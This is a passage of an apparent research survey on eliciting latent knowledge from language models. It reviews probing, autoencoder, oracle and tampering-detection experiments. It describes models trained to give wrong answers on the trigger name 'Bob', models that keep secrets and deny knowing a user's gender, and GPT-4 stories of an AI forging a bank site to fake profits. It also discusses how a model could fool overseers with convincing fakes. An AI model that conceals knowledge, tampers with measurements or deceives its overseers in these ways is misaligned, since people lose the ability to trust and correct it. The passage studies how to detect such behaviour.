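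The models relied partly on wording. Their accuracy varied with an item's length and with the accuracy of a crude baseline that only adds up word meanings and ignores word order. People's accuracy did not follow the baseline. Replacing the names and objects in an item, which should make no difference, changed two models' scores by up to 0.07. If a model relies on such cues instead of a single variable, a simple reporter would work on typical phrasings and fail on unusual ones.

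The models also contained information that their answers to direct questions did not show. Ivanova and colleagues compared the probability a model gave each sentence with the answers it gave when asked to rate the sentences or choose between them. The probabilities were more accurate in nearly all cases. Some models gave every sentence the same rating.

Spatial concepts remain difficult for more recent models. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored highest among models that answered in text on a broad set of spatial tasks, with 61.0 overall against 87.8 for people. The gap was larger on the understanding part of the test, at 44.3 against 85.7. Models struggled mainly with keeping track of spatial relations and converting them from one viewpoint to another, and less with reasoning in several steps.

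A poor score could mean that a model has no variable for "left of", or that it has one but doesn't use it reliably. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the second possibility, at least for simple relations. It finds that a language model stores these relations in a few directions and combines them in a geometrically consistent way, so a linear probe could read them. The translation from the model's concepts to human ones is then short, even though the model sometimes gets the layout of the room wrong.

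### What sparse autoencoders find and what they leave out

All these studies start from human concepts and look for them in the model. A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite direction. It is a small second network that takes a model's activations h and rewrites them as a sum

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which each d is a fixed direction and each f says how strongly that direction is present. There may be millions of directions, but training penalises the autoencoder for using more than a few at once. Nobody tells it which concepts to look for. Researchers call the directions features, and work out afterwards what each one seems to represent.

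In 2024, Anthropic applied this method to a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the features looked familiar, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, whose closest features included Alcatraz and San Francisco. That same year, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. If one of these features really were the concept in a question, specifying it would take about 24 bits, and the third premise would easily hold for that question.

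These results are fairly weak evidence about translation length, although some people took them as close to conclusive evidence that language models think in human abstractions. They are certainly not what one would expect from a system whose every part is alien. One reason the evidence is weak is that the autoencoders miss a lot. When OpenAI's researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing part might consist of ordinary but rare concepts that a larger autoencoder would pick up, or of machinery that doesn't divide into separate features at all. We can't tell which from the size of the loss.

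Labelling adds its own bias. Researchers typically name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and finding what they have in common. This shows that strong activation goes with the concept, but not that the concept reliably activates the feature, or what the feature represents when it is weakly active. OpenAI researchers found a neuron in the older model GPT-2 that seemed to represent the word "stop" but was inactive for most uses of the word. It responded to "don't stop" and "won't stop". That neuron could still be described simply, but other features respond to certain words in, for example, financial news, and nobody can explain why they respond to those words and not the neighbouring ones.

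A stricter test would use the label alone to predict how active the feature should be on every piece of text, replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. This takes a lot of computation, and some researchers who build autoencoders expect existing ones to do badly on it.

Even a feature label that is accurate on ordinary text might be wrong in the cases ELK is about. A feature that matches the diamond's presence in every scene checked so far could still represent only that the footage looks normal. More ordinary scenes will not rule this out, so researchers need tampered scenes where they already know whether the diamond is there.

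### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic makes it easier to compare a model's internal concepts with human ones, because a question like "What is 36 + 59?" has an undisputed answer, people learn an explicit method at school, and the calculation is small enough to trace. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) traces how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B add. When both numbers are below 100, these models get 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of sums right, respectively.

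They found that the models store a number a as a kind of helix. The value along one direction in the activations rises steadily with a. Other directions come in pairs, and each pair traces out a circle that the number moves around as it grows. The four main circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where the period is how much the number must grow to complete a turn. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T, which the model stores as a cosine and a sine. Together with the value that rises steadily, that makes nine quantities for each number.

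To add two numbers, one adds their angles on every dial and drops any full turns:

| Period of the dial | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | What it settles about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The last dial is unreliable on its own because neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial with period 10 they are 36° apart, so it takes a much larger error to change the final 5. The straight line separates 95 from 195, which have the same position on all four dials.

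GPT-J carries out these steps in different layers. It first places 36 and 59 on their helices where each number appears in the text. A few attention heads, the parts that move information between positions, copy both helices to the end of the text, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The processing blocks of layers 14 to 18 build the helix for 95, and those of layers 19 to 27 use it to raise the probability of "95" as the next piece of text.

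How the model performs the crucial step of combining two helices into one is still partly a guess. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, but they could not isolate this calculation in the network. On the dial with period 10, the identity gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), which rounds to −1, the cosine of 180°.

There is good evidence that the model uses the helix. The researchers changed the first number in a sum, ran GPT-J on it, and replaced the activations for the new number with the fitted helix for the original one. This raised the model's score for the original answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the actual activations and 3.1 for a polynomial fit of the same size. Few autoencoder features have passed a similar test. But the helix did less well on multiplication by 1.5 and on division, so the models probably store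 other information about numbers too.

People can understand all of this. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits work similarly, since the last digit also starts again every ten numbers. Still, nobody would have learned about the dials by asking the model. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. People explain addition this way in its training text, so a human simulator would give the same explanation.

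Two similar questions have quite different translations. "Does 36 + 59 involve a carry?" is about the numbers. A reporter can answer it with a short rule, even if the model never computes it, by reading a 6 and a 9 off the two dials with period 10 and checking whether they total at least ten. "Did you carry a one?" is about the model's own working, and the correct answer appears to be no. A fuller answer would have to describe dials or parallel routes, which took a research project to find.

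### Which questions have short translations

Unfamiliar methods of calculation don't undermine the third premise as long as the results can be read from the model, as they can in the addition example. The premise seems fairly likely to hold for questions about what kind of thing something is and about simple relations that people often write about. It seems less likely to hold for colours, textures and movements in a model trained only on text.

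Answering "Is the diamond still in the vault?" requires several of these at once. The reporter has to find the category "diamond" and the relation "in", both of which a simple reporter appears able to find. It also has to find the model's representation of whether this is the same diamond as before, after events that the camera may not have shown. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* did not test movement, or whether the model represents objects as persisting over time. Sorting words into categories doesn't test persistence either, and a model can do well on most EWoK items without tracking an object through a long sequence of events.

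Language models could contain concepts with long translations that nobody has noticed, because researchers mostly study the concepts they know how to look for. Experimenters who need labelled examples and a working probe will tend to choose questions with short translations. Their experiments may therefore test an ELK method on easier cases than the model as a whole would provide, and could keep giving encouraging results even if many of the model's concepts are unlike human ones.

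## What have elicitation experiments on language models found?

Elicitation experiments on language models often succeed, but a good score is little evidence for or against the disanalogy argument until we know what kind of knowledge the experimenters were trying to elicit. If an ordinary human word names that knowledge and the model already stores it in one or two directions, shared concepts could explain the success. Nearly every experiment so far fits this description, at least roughly.

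### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), tests whether researchers can find out what a model knows without using any correct answers. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for each version. From each "Yes" version they subtract the average over all the "Yes" versions, and they do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and a probability p⁻ that the "No" version is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

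L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is for consistency, and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term, for confidence, adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 for the cats. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If the probe gave 0.5 for both versions, the loss would be 0.25, and if it gave 0.9 for both, the loss would be 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. For the final answer, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85, a fairly confident yes.

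But a probe that gives 0.2 and 0.9 also has a loss of 0.05, and its outputs imply that cats aren't mammals. Minimizing the loss can produce a direction that separates true statements from false ones, but it doesn't determine which side is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result. They also describe a possible way to identify the true side without labels, using statements joined with "and".

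"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including sentiment, news topics, story endings and common sense. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. These averages leave out one model that had already trained on most of the datasets. Compared with asking directly, CCS raised T5's accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% but lowered RoBERTa's by about two points.

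In a further test, closer to ELK, the researchers began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions to push the model towards giving wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS, applied to UnifiedQA's activations, scored 82.1% without the misleading questions and 83.8% with them.

A positive review and a plausible ending are concepts people already have words for. CCS also assumes that the model represents them simply, since it can only work where a small probe trained on labels would also have worked. In the toy vault, this is the case where the translator needs 12 bits to pick out a direction and one more for its sign. CCS is meant to get the 12 bits from logic alone, but finding the sign requires other information. The direction may also be the wrong one. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*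 (2024) points out that some other feature may be more prominent than knowledge, and experiments have shown such methods picking up another speaker's opinion.

### Models that err when they see "Bob"

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make mistakes on cue, whereas UnifiedQA's mistakes were a by-product of an odd prompt. They fine-tuned eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, which made 96 models. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow task.) Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a particular error when it contains "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 21 +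 34 = 65. When asked whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, it answers based on whether the city is in the Eastern one.

The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that tracks either one would fit the training labels. The two answers differ only on Bob's prompts, much as the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only after training.

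The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the scores for untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for untruthful contexts and 0.87 for truthful ones.

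The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well as at its best layer on the kind of data it was trained on. This rule doesn't require knowing the right answers to Bob's questions.

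CCS did less well here, recovering 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This is disappointing because the appeal of a method that needs no labels is that you can train it on questions nobody can answer.

They also tried raising an alarm when the model's processing looked abnormal, instead of recovering the answer. They collected the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and measured how far each new example lay from it. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. In principle, an alarm only requires normal and abnormal processing to differ, so it might work even on a model whose concepts we can't translate into ours. In this experiment, though, the alarm still relied on the truth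 being easy to read, because it used probes trained on correct answers.

A probe trained on correct labels found the truth almost as well in Bob's prompts as in Alice's, with AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.867. The questions covered topics such as capital cities, arithmetic and the tone of reviews, which the models had presumably learned about in pretraining, and fine-tuning added the errors without erasing that knowledge. Most of the fine-tuning also adjusted only a small set of added parameters. When the researchers fine-tuned all of the parameters, the best probe's recovery on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. Concepts that the models share with humans can explain most of the probes' success, but the experiment still shows that a simple probe can find the right answer when a model's output is systematically wrong.

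### Weak supervisors and strong students

In the OpenAI study of 2023, where a small language model labels examples for a much larger one, Burns and colleagues summarised each result as the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the large model when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, then PGR is 50%. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of zero.

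Results differed greatly between three kinds of task:

| Task | What the student predicts | Gap recovered with plain training | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two labels, such as positive or negative | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
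| Reward modelling | Which of several chatbot replies people preferred | About 10%; almost never above 20% | Improves little, if at all |

On the language tasks, adding a "confidence loss" helped a great deal when the gap between the models was large. Its simplest form mixes the supervisor's label with the student's current prediction, rounded to yes or no. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, but the student gives it more than 0.5. With equal weights, the student's training target is (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65, which still favours "yes". For the smallest supervisor and largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for small students.

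EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiments with a model of half a billion parameters supervising one of 8 billion. The larger model beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to do so. The confidence loss helped on 16 of them, which could easily be due to chance, and none of the group's other modifications reliably helped.

The group's explanation resembles the argument about complexity penalties in the 2021 ELK report. The labels fit the supervisor's crude rules better than the truth, but the student starts with a strong bias towards the truth because it already represents the task. With limited training, this bias outweighs the better fit. A student with no concept of the task would lack the bias, so on this account the result depends on shared concepts.

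The position of the language tasks in the ordering of the three tasks fits the disanalogy argument well. These tasks ask about things with common names, and pretraining leakage probably helped. The position of chess also fits reasonably well, since players have words for forks and pins, but no short description identifies the best move in an arbitrary position.

Reward modelling fits this argument badly, because what people like in a chatbot's reply is a very human concept, yet it had the worst results. The argument could still hold if the translation is long even for this concept. Raters' preferences may combine accuracy, tone, length and much else, in proportions that no single direction in the model represents. There is some evidence for this. When Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, without telling it which ones people preferred, PGR rose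 by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. They had expected this training to make the task more prominent in the student's internals, although practice on similar text might have helped for other reasons.

Several possible explanations for this ordering have nothing to do with concepts. Students partly learned to copy their supervisors' errors, and stopping training at the ideal moment would have added about 5 points to PGR in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Finding that moment requires correct labels, so this isn't a usable method. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on how well a student can do, and finds that the main limits come from the quality of the weak model and from training the student too hard on the weak model's labels. Chess also required the student to produce a move, while the language tasks had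 only two options. There are only three kinds of task and they differ in all these ways, so the ordering is only weak evidence for the disanalogy argument.

A smaller result from the same study bears more directly on translation length. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to train a linear probe on the large model's final activations, and it averaged 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model on those labels gave 82%, so a linear probe could not fully read these concepts from the last layer. But when they first fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels and then trained a probe with correct ones, the probe reached 78%, which means that training on flawed labels had made the correct concepts easier to read. This is encouraging for elicitation, but it presumably works only if the model already has the concept.

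*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests a different way of coping with flawed feedback. A model checked a user's answers to addition problems, and the training reward partly favored agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong. Each training prompt included a label for how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the model was told that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a setting it had never seen before. It then endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers on average, against 47.9% after the same training without labels. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, and in the other three it stayed about as agreeable as the original model. The problems involved only one-digit addition, which a model of this size certainly knows and can express.

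### The vault as a computer program

None of these experiments involves sensors that someone could tamper with. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets that do, and they are the closest thing in text to the SmartVault. In one of them, each example is a short Python program that creates a vault containing a Diamond object, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each run several lines of code. At the end, three checks that stand in for the cameras test whether the vault's shiniest item is as shiny as a diamond, whether its hardest item is as hard as one, and whether printing the vault's contents shows the word "Diamond".

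The checks can all pass even when the diamond is gone. In one program, the robber removes the diamond but a rock of equal hardness remains, and earlier lines have replaced the functions that report shininess and print the contents. A detector has to distinguish such cases from those where the diamond is present.

The detector is trained on 5,000 trusted programs, built from 29 simple kinds of action that never fool the checks, and 20,000 untrusted programs that can include 76 further kinds of action. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, all the checks pass although the diamond is gone. The training data include the results of the checks for every program, but not what really happened in the untrusted ones. The trusted programs correspond to the scenes that people in the ELK story fully understand.

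Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a small code model to predict the checks, which makes it a predictor in the ELK sense. They then tried several ways of turning it into a detector. One method uses programs in which the checks disagree, for example when the hardness check passes but the shininess check fails. Disagreement means something odd must have happened, so they trained a probe to recognise the oddity and then looked for it in programs where all three checks pass.

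On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. According to the paper's discussion of results, none came close to the performance of a model trained on the true answers, but according to its summary table, all four did. The pattern was the same with models that had not been pretrained on code, and with obfuscated programs, which makes it less likely that the techniques depended on a code model recognising familiar code.

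The other datasets were harder. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit but may forge the bank's website instead. A detector given true labels could tell real profits from faked ones almost perfectly. The best technique that didn't use true labels did much worse, and some simple ones tended to rank faked profits above real ones. In another dataset, the detector had to tell correct programs from incorrect ones that pass their tests, and no technique closed much of the gap with a detector given true labels.

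The questions, such as whether the diamond is in the list or the money is in the account, are as familiar as those in the other experiments. For the stories, the near-perfect score with true labels suggests that the translation is also fairly short. Yet the techniques still missed much of the information available in the model. A familiar concept with a short translation is therefore not enough to make elicitation succeed, which limits how much of the success in other experiments can be attributed to shared concepts alone.

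These tests are artificial, however. The researchers wrote the tampering into the vault programs by hand, from templates, so a detector might exploit patterns that an AI's own tampering wouldn't show. They consider the vault programs the least realistic of the four datasets.

### Models that keep a secret

By 2025, researchers had begun training models to use knowledge while refusing to reveal it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play the party game Taboo. The model gives hints about a secret word but never says it, and the word doesn't appear in its prompt or training data. Both ordinary prompting and interpretability tools recovered the word.

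A larger study later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added two more kinds of secret. One model learned to follow encoded instructions in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without ever decoding them for the user. Another learned to give advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. To compare elicitation methods, Cywiński and colleagues gave each method's output to a smaller language model and had it guess the secret.

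The most successful methods relied on the model's text rather than its internals. In one, the researchers write the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they have the model write the user's next message, because it was trained to keep secrets mainly in its role as assistant. With both methods, guesses about the hidden instructions and the user's gender were correct over 90% of the time.

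Interpretability tools helped less, although for those two secrets they still did better than reading the conversation alone. The tools included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would favour if its computation stopped there. When the researchers demanded the secret outright, almost nothing worked well for the Taboo model. They think this is because a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret, in which case there may be nothing in the activations to find. This difficulty doesn't depend on whether the model's concepts are human-like, because a reporter can only translate what the predictor is representing at the time.

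In an earlier draft, the interpretability tools looked much better on Taboo because the researchers had trained the model on little besides the game, which left traces of the word throughout its activations. They fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. More generally, the way an experimenter plants a fact can make it much easier to find than a fact the model learned by itself.

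The secrets included "gold", "female" and "reply in Polish". The logit lens can only return items from the model's vocabulary, so it works only if there is a word for the secret. These experiments are a good test of whether one can elicit information that a model withholds, but they hardly test translation.

### Training one model to describe another's activations

A probe can be used to answer only one question, which someone has to choose in advance. Researchers have since trained language models to describe another model's activations in English. These models are closer than probes to the reporter needed for ELK.

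In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the model under study to answer questions about the original model's activations, which they inserted into the copy's prompt in place of ordinary words. The roughly one million training examples included questions about hidden instructions to the model, yes/no questions such as whether a review was positive, and tasks that involved guessing the text before or after a given passage. They then tested these "oracles" on the secret-keeping models, whose activations they had not used in training.

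The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On the hidden instructions it scored 59% against 52%, well below what starting the model's reply for it had achieved. In a third test, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. Oracles for the open models correctly answered questions about the person, such as their favourite food, about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

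The low scores may partly reflect how the models stored the facts. The fine-tuned models answered open questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. The oracles also contribute to the low scores because they tend to guess when they can't determine the answer.

The test with names addresses a worry about all such methods. Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle could reconstruct the text and answer from that, without learning anything about how the model interpreted it. Such an oracle would resemble the human simulator. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies this kind of reconstruction as one of the main reasons oracles are hard to evaluate.

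Oracles also need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't need them. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first turns an activation vector h into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild h from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model when the reconstruction is close to h, so a text that leaves out something important about the activations earns a lower reward because it makes the reconstruction less accurate.

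This objective does not ensure that the text is true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by training both models on summaries written by Claude before reinforcement learning, and by penalising the first model for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The trained pairs account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, where 0% would mean always guessing the average and 100% a perfect reconstruction. The texts often contain invented details, though these tend to fit the general theme.

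In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The autoencoder's text for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed the text to describe a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". Here the description did track something the model was using, though a rabbit is a very ordinary concept to find in a children's rhyme.

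The English text in the middle limits what such a method can find. If a model had a concept with no short English description, the text would have to leave it out or replace it with something similar, and the loss would show up only as part of the 20% to 40% that the reconstruction misses. The missing part could also be unimportant detail, so we can't tell from the figure whether the model has such concepts.

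There is also evidence that the texts are less about the model than they seem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Anurin that publicly released autoencoders mostly summarise their input. Texts made from one model's activations could still be used to reconstruct another's, though the loss in quality was equal to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The information that remains useful for the second model is probably common to both, and its most obvious source is the passage both models were given.

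Knowledge that isn't in the passage is therefore a better test. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts an original model's activations from those of a version that plays Taboo, then has an autoencoder describe the difference. This recovers the secret word for most of the Taboo models, and further training on such differences improves the results.

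The knowledge in those tests was still planted. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, look for knowledge that a model acquired in pretraining and can't report well. They chose three facts that should help a model predict text: the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or only the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations at a few points in the document. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the document.

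This result is perhaps the nearest of these to ELK in its original sense, because nobody put the knowledge in the model or trained the model to hide it. However, the autoencoder is also a trained language model, so it may work out some of the answer instead of reading it from Qwen3-8B. The researchers also chose human categories, such as three age groups, although the cues behind them may be subtle. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate when it read the documents itself, so a better model could state what was latent in Qwen3-8B.

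All of the study's measures improved in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the training replaces facts that matter to people with details that are more useful for reconstructing the activations. Accuracy on the age of blog authors stopped improving early, and changes to the method did not affect it. The activations may contain little information about age, since even Claude Opus 4.8 was much worse at inferring age from the text than at inferring the other two facts.

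## Is elicitation still hard when the model and the human share concepts?

Shared concepts could explain most of the successes so far, but the disanalogy argument also assumes that a short translation makes elicitation easy. That was true in the toy vault, but only because the human simulator needed 5,000 bits. To predict the next line of a witness statement well, a text-trained model has to infer what the witness saw and believes, so it may already contain most of a human simulator.

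### When both reporters are cheap

With a ready direction for what a person would say, the simulator costs 13 bits, the same as the cheapest translator. The three versions of the vault then compare as follows:

| How the predictor stores the position | Translation length | Simpler reporter, if the simulator costs 5,000 bits | Simpler reporter, if the simulator costs 13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ready "diamond in vault" direction | 13 bits | Direct translator | Neither |
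| Three coordinates | About 40 bits | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| An arbitrary code for each position | About 11,400 bits | Human simulator | Human simulator |

The penalty no longer selects the translator in any version. Where the two reporters tie, it also stops protecting against bad labels. Before, the translator scored better as long as λ × (5,000 − 13) was greater than δ, the reduction in loss that the simulator gets by copying the labellers' mistakes. In a tie, the left side is zero, so any mistake the simulator can predict gives it the better score.

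Christiano worked through a similar case in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, also with invented figures. A predictor's model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify, and the rules for translating it into natural language take another 10,000. But the model already includes people who use language, so a reporter can instead use 1,000 bits to point to the model's prediction of what people will write in the training set.

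He tried to offset the bits that the translator adds. Training would fix both reporters and half of the world model before filling in any facts about how people answer questions. It would then accept only versions of those facts that make the two reporters agree on the training questions. If one in 2^10,000 versions passes, this condition saves 10,000 bits, because the translator already contains most of what there is to learn about how people use words. The total is a trillion + 11,000 − 10,000 bits, or a trillion + 1,000, the same as for the simulator alone.

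So the scheme can at best produce a tie. To break it, Christiano proposed adding labels from a slower, more careful process that catches some of people's mistakes. In a follow-up post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he wrote that he didn't think he had succeeded but was fairly optimistic that some approach would work.

### What Carol thinks

Language models seem to represent people's beliefs compactly. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct to estimate how likely a claim is from a character's point of view. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) looked for the parts of a network that keep such beliefs separate from the facts.

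In one of their tests, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Three models with about 7 billion parameters did this reliably, whichever painter came last, while three with about 3 billion did not. When the researchers swapped which painter Carol sees, the answer changed in about 99% of cases. This is a simple version of a human simulator, because the model works out what someone would conclude from a limited view, such as a labeller's view through the vault's camera.

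In another test, the text says that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red. Steele and colleagues copied small parts of the activations from one prompt into another to see which parts controlled the answer. One part holds a colour and works the same way for beliefs and reality. Another, at the end of the question, determines which colour the model gives. Copying this second part from a prompt about a belief switched the answer from the real colour to Anna's in every test, and copying it from a prompt about reality did the reverse. When they removed the second part from OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to zero on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality.

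Belief and reality each depend on a similarly small part of the network, so a preference for simple reporters doesn't obviously favour one that reports reality over one that reports belief. The models usually gave the real colour when the question mentioned neither belief nor reality, which is mildly encouraging. But in these prompts "reality" is whatever the text says, so the results don't show whether a model separates people's beliefs from facts that nobody has written down. The prompts are also very simple, and predicting what a security expert would conclude from doctored footage could take far more than 13 bits.

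### Trees and papier-mâché

*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a post by Leo Gao, gives a reason to expect the human simulator even when the question uses an everyday word such as "tree". People use some procedure to decide whether something is a tree, and a good enough fake will fool them. A model that has to predict their behaviour does best if it learns this procedure, including its faults, because it can then predict that they will call the fake a tree.

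People want to know whether the thing is *actually* a tree. Gao considers defining this as the verdict they would reach after studying as much biology as they wanted, but points out that the process might take extremely long, never settle, or settle on something wrong. Even if the concept is well defined, it predicts what people do now less well than the fallible procedure does. Asking the model in plain English for the "actual" answer doesn't help either, because the model still has to connect that word to one of its concepts.

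Text also records what happens after people get things wrong. If a jeweller in a story takes a fake diamond for a real one, a buyer may scratch it in the next chapter. A model that tracked only the jeweller's opinion would predict that chapter badly, so having some concept of how things really are helps a model predict text. But it helps because somebody eventually discovers the mistake and writes about it, and in the cases ELK is for, perhaps nobody ever finds out.

 

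*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives some support to this worry. It describes the linearly encoded "truth" in language models as consistency with most examples in the training data. Such a feature would represent a false claim as true if nearly everyone believed it.

A commenter on Gao's post accepted the argument for models that only predict text, but not for models that also learn by acting. The commenter argued that if a person asks a model to cut down a tree and rewards it for doing so, the model must learn how human concepts correspond to things in the world. The model would then learn to elicit knowledge anyway, and researchers would only have to find the mechanism and check that it is robust. Gao replied that the reward still comes from a person the model can fool, for instance by cutting down the tree and putting a papier-mâché one in its place. Interaction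 gives people more chances to notice a fake, so it probably reduces the number of lasting mistakes, but it provides no training signal about the ones that remain.

Gao's claim is about systems far more capable than people. Gao accepts that fallible human concepts might be good enough for a less capable system that helps build its successor. Much of Gao's remaining optimism rests on the possibility that the concept "actually a tree" is also useful for the model's own best predictions, or is easy to compute from the concepts the model uses to make them.

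### Searching for truth and finding Alice's opinion

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains a probe to find truth without human labels, so the probe can't copy labellers' mistakes. Its loss only requires the probe to be confident and to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) proved that a probe can meet both conditions without tracking truth.

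A probe can reach zero loss, the lowest possible, by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an odd number of words. The probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. The loss is zero because the two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero. A probe that tracks odd word counts outputs yes for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats birds?" because each has three words.

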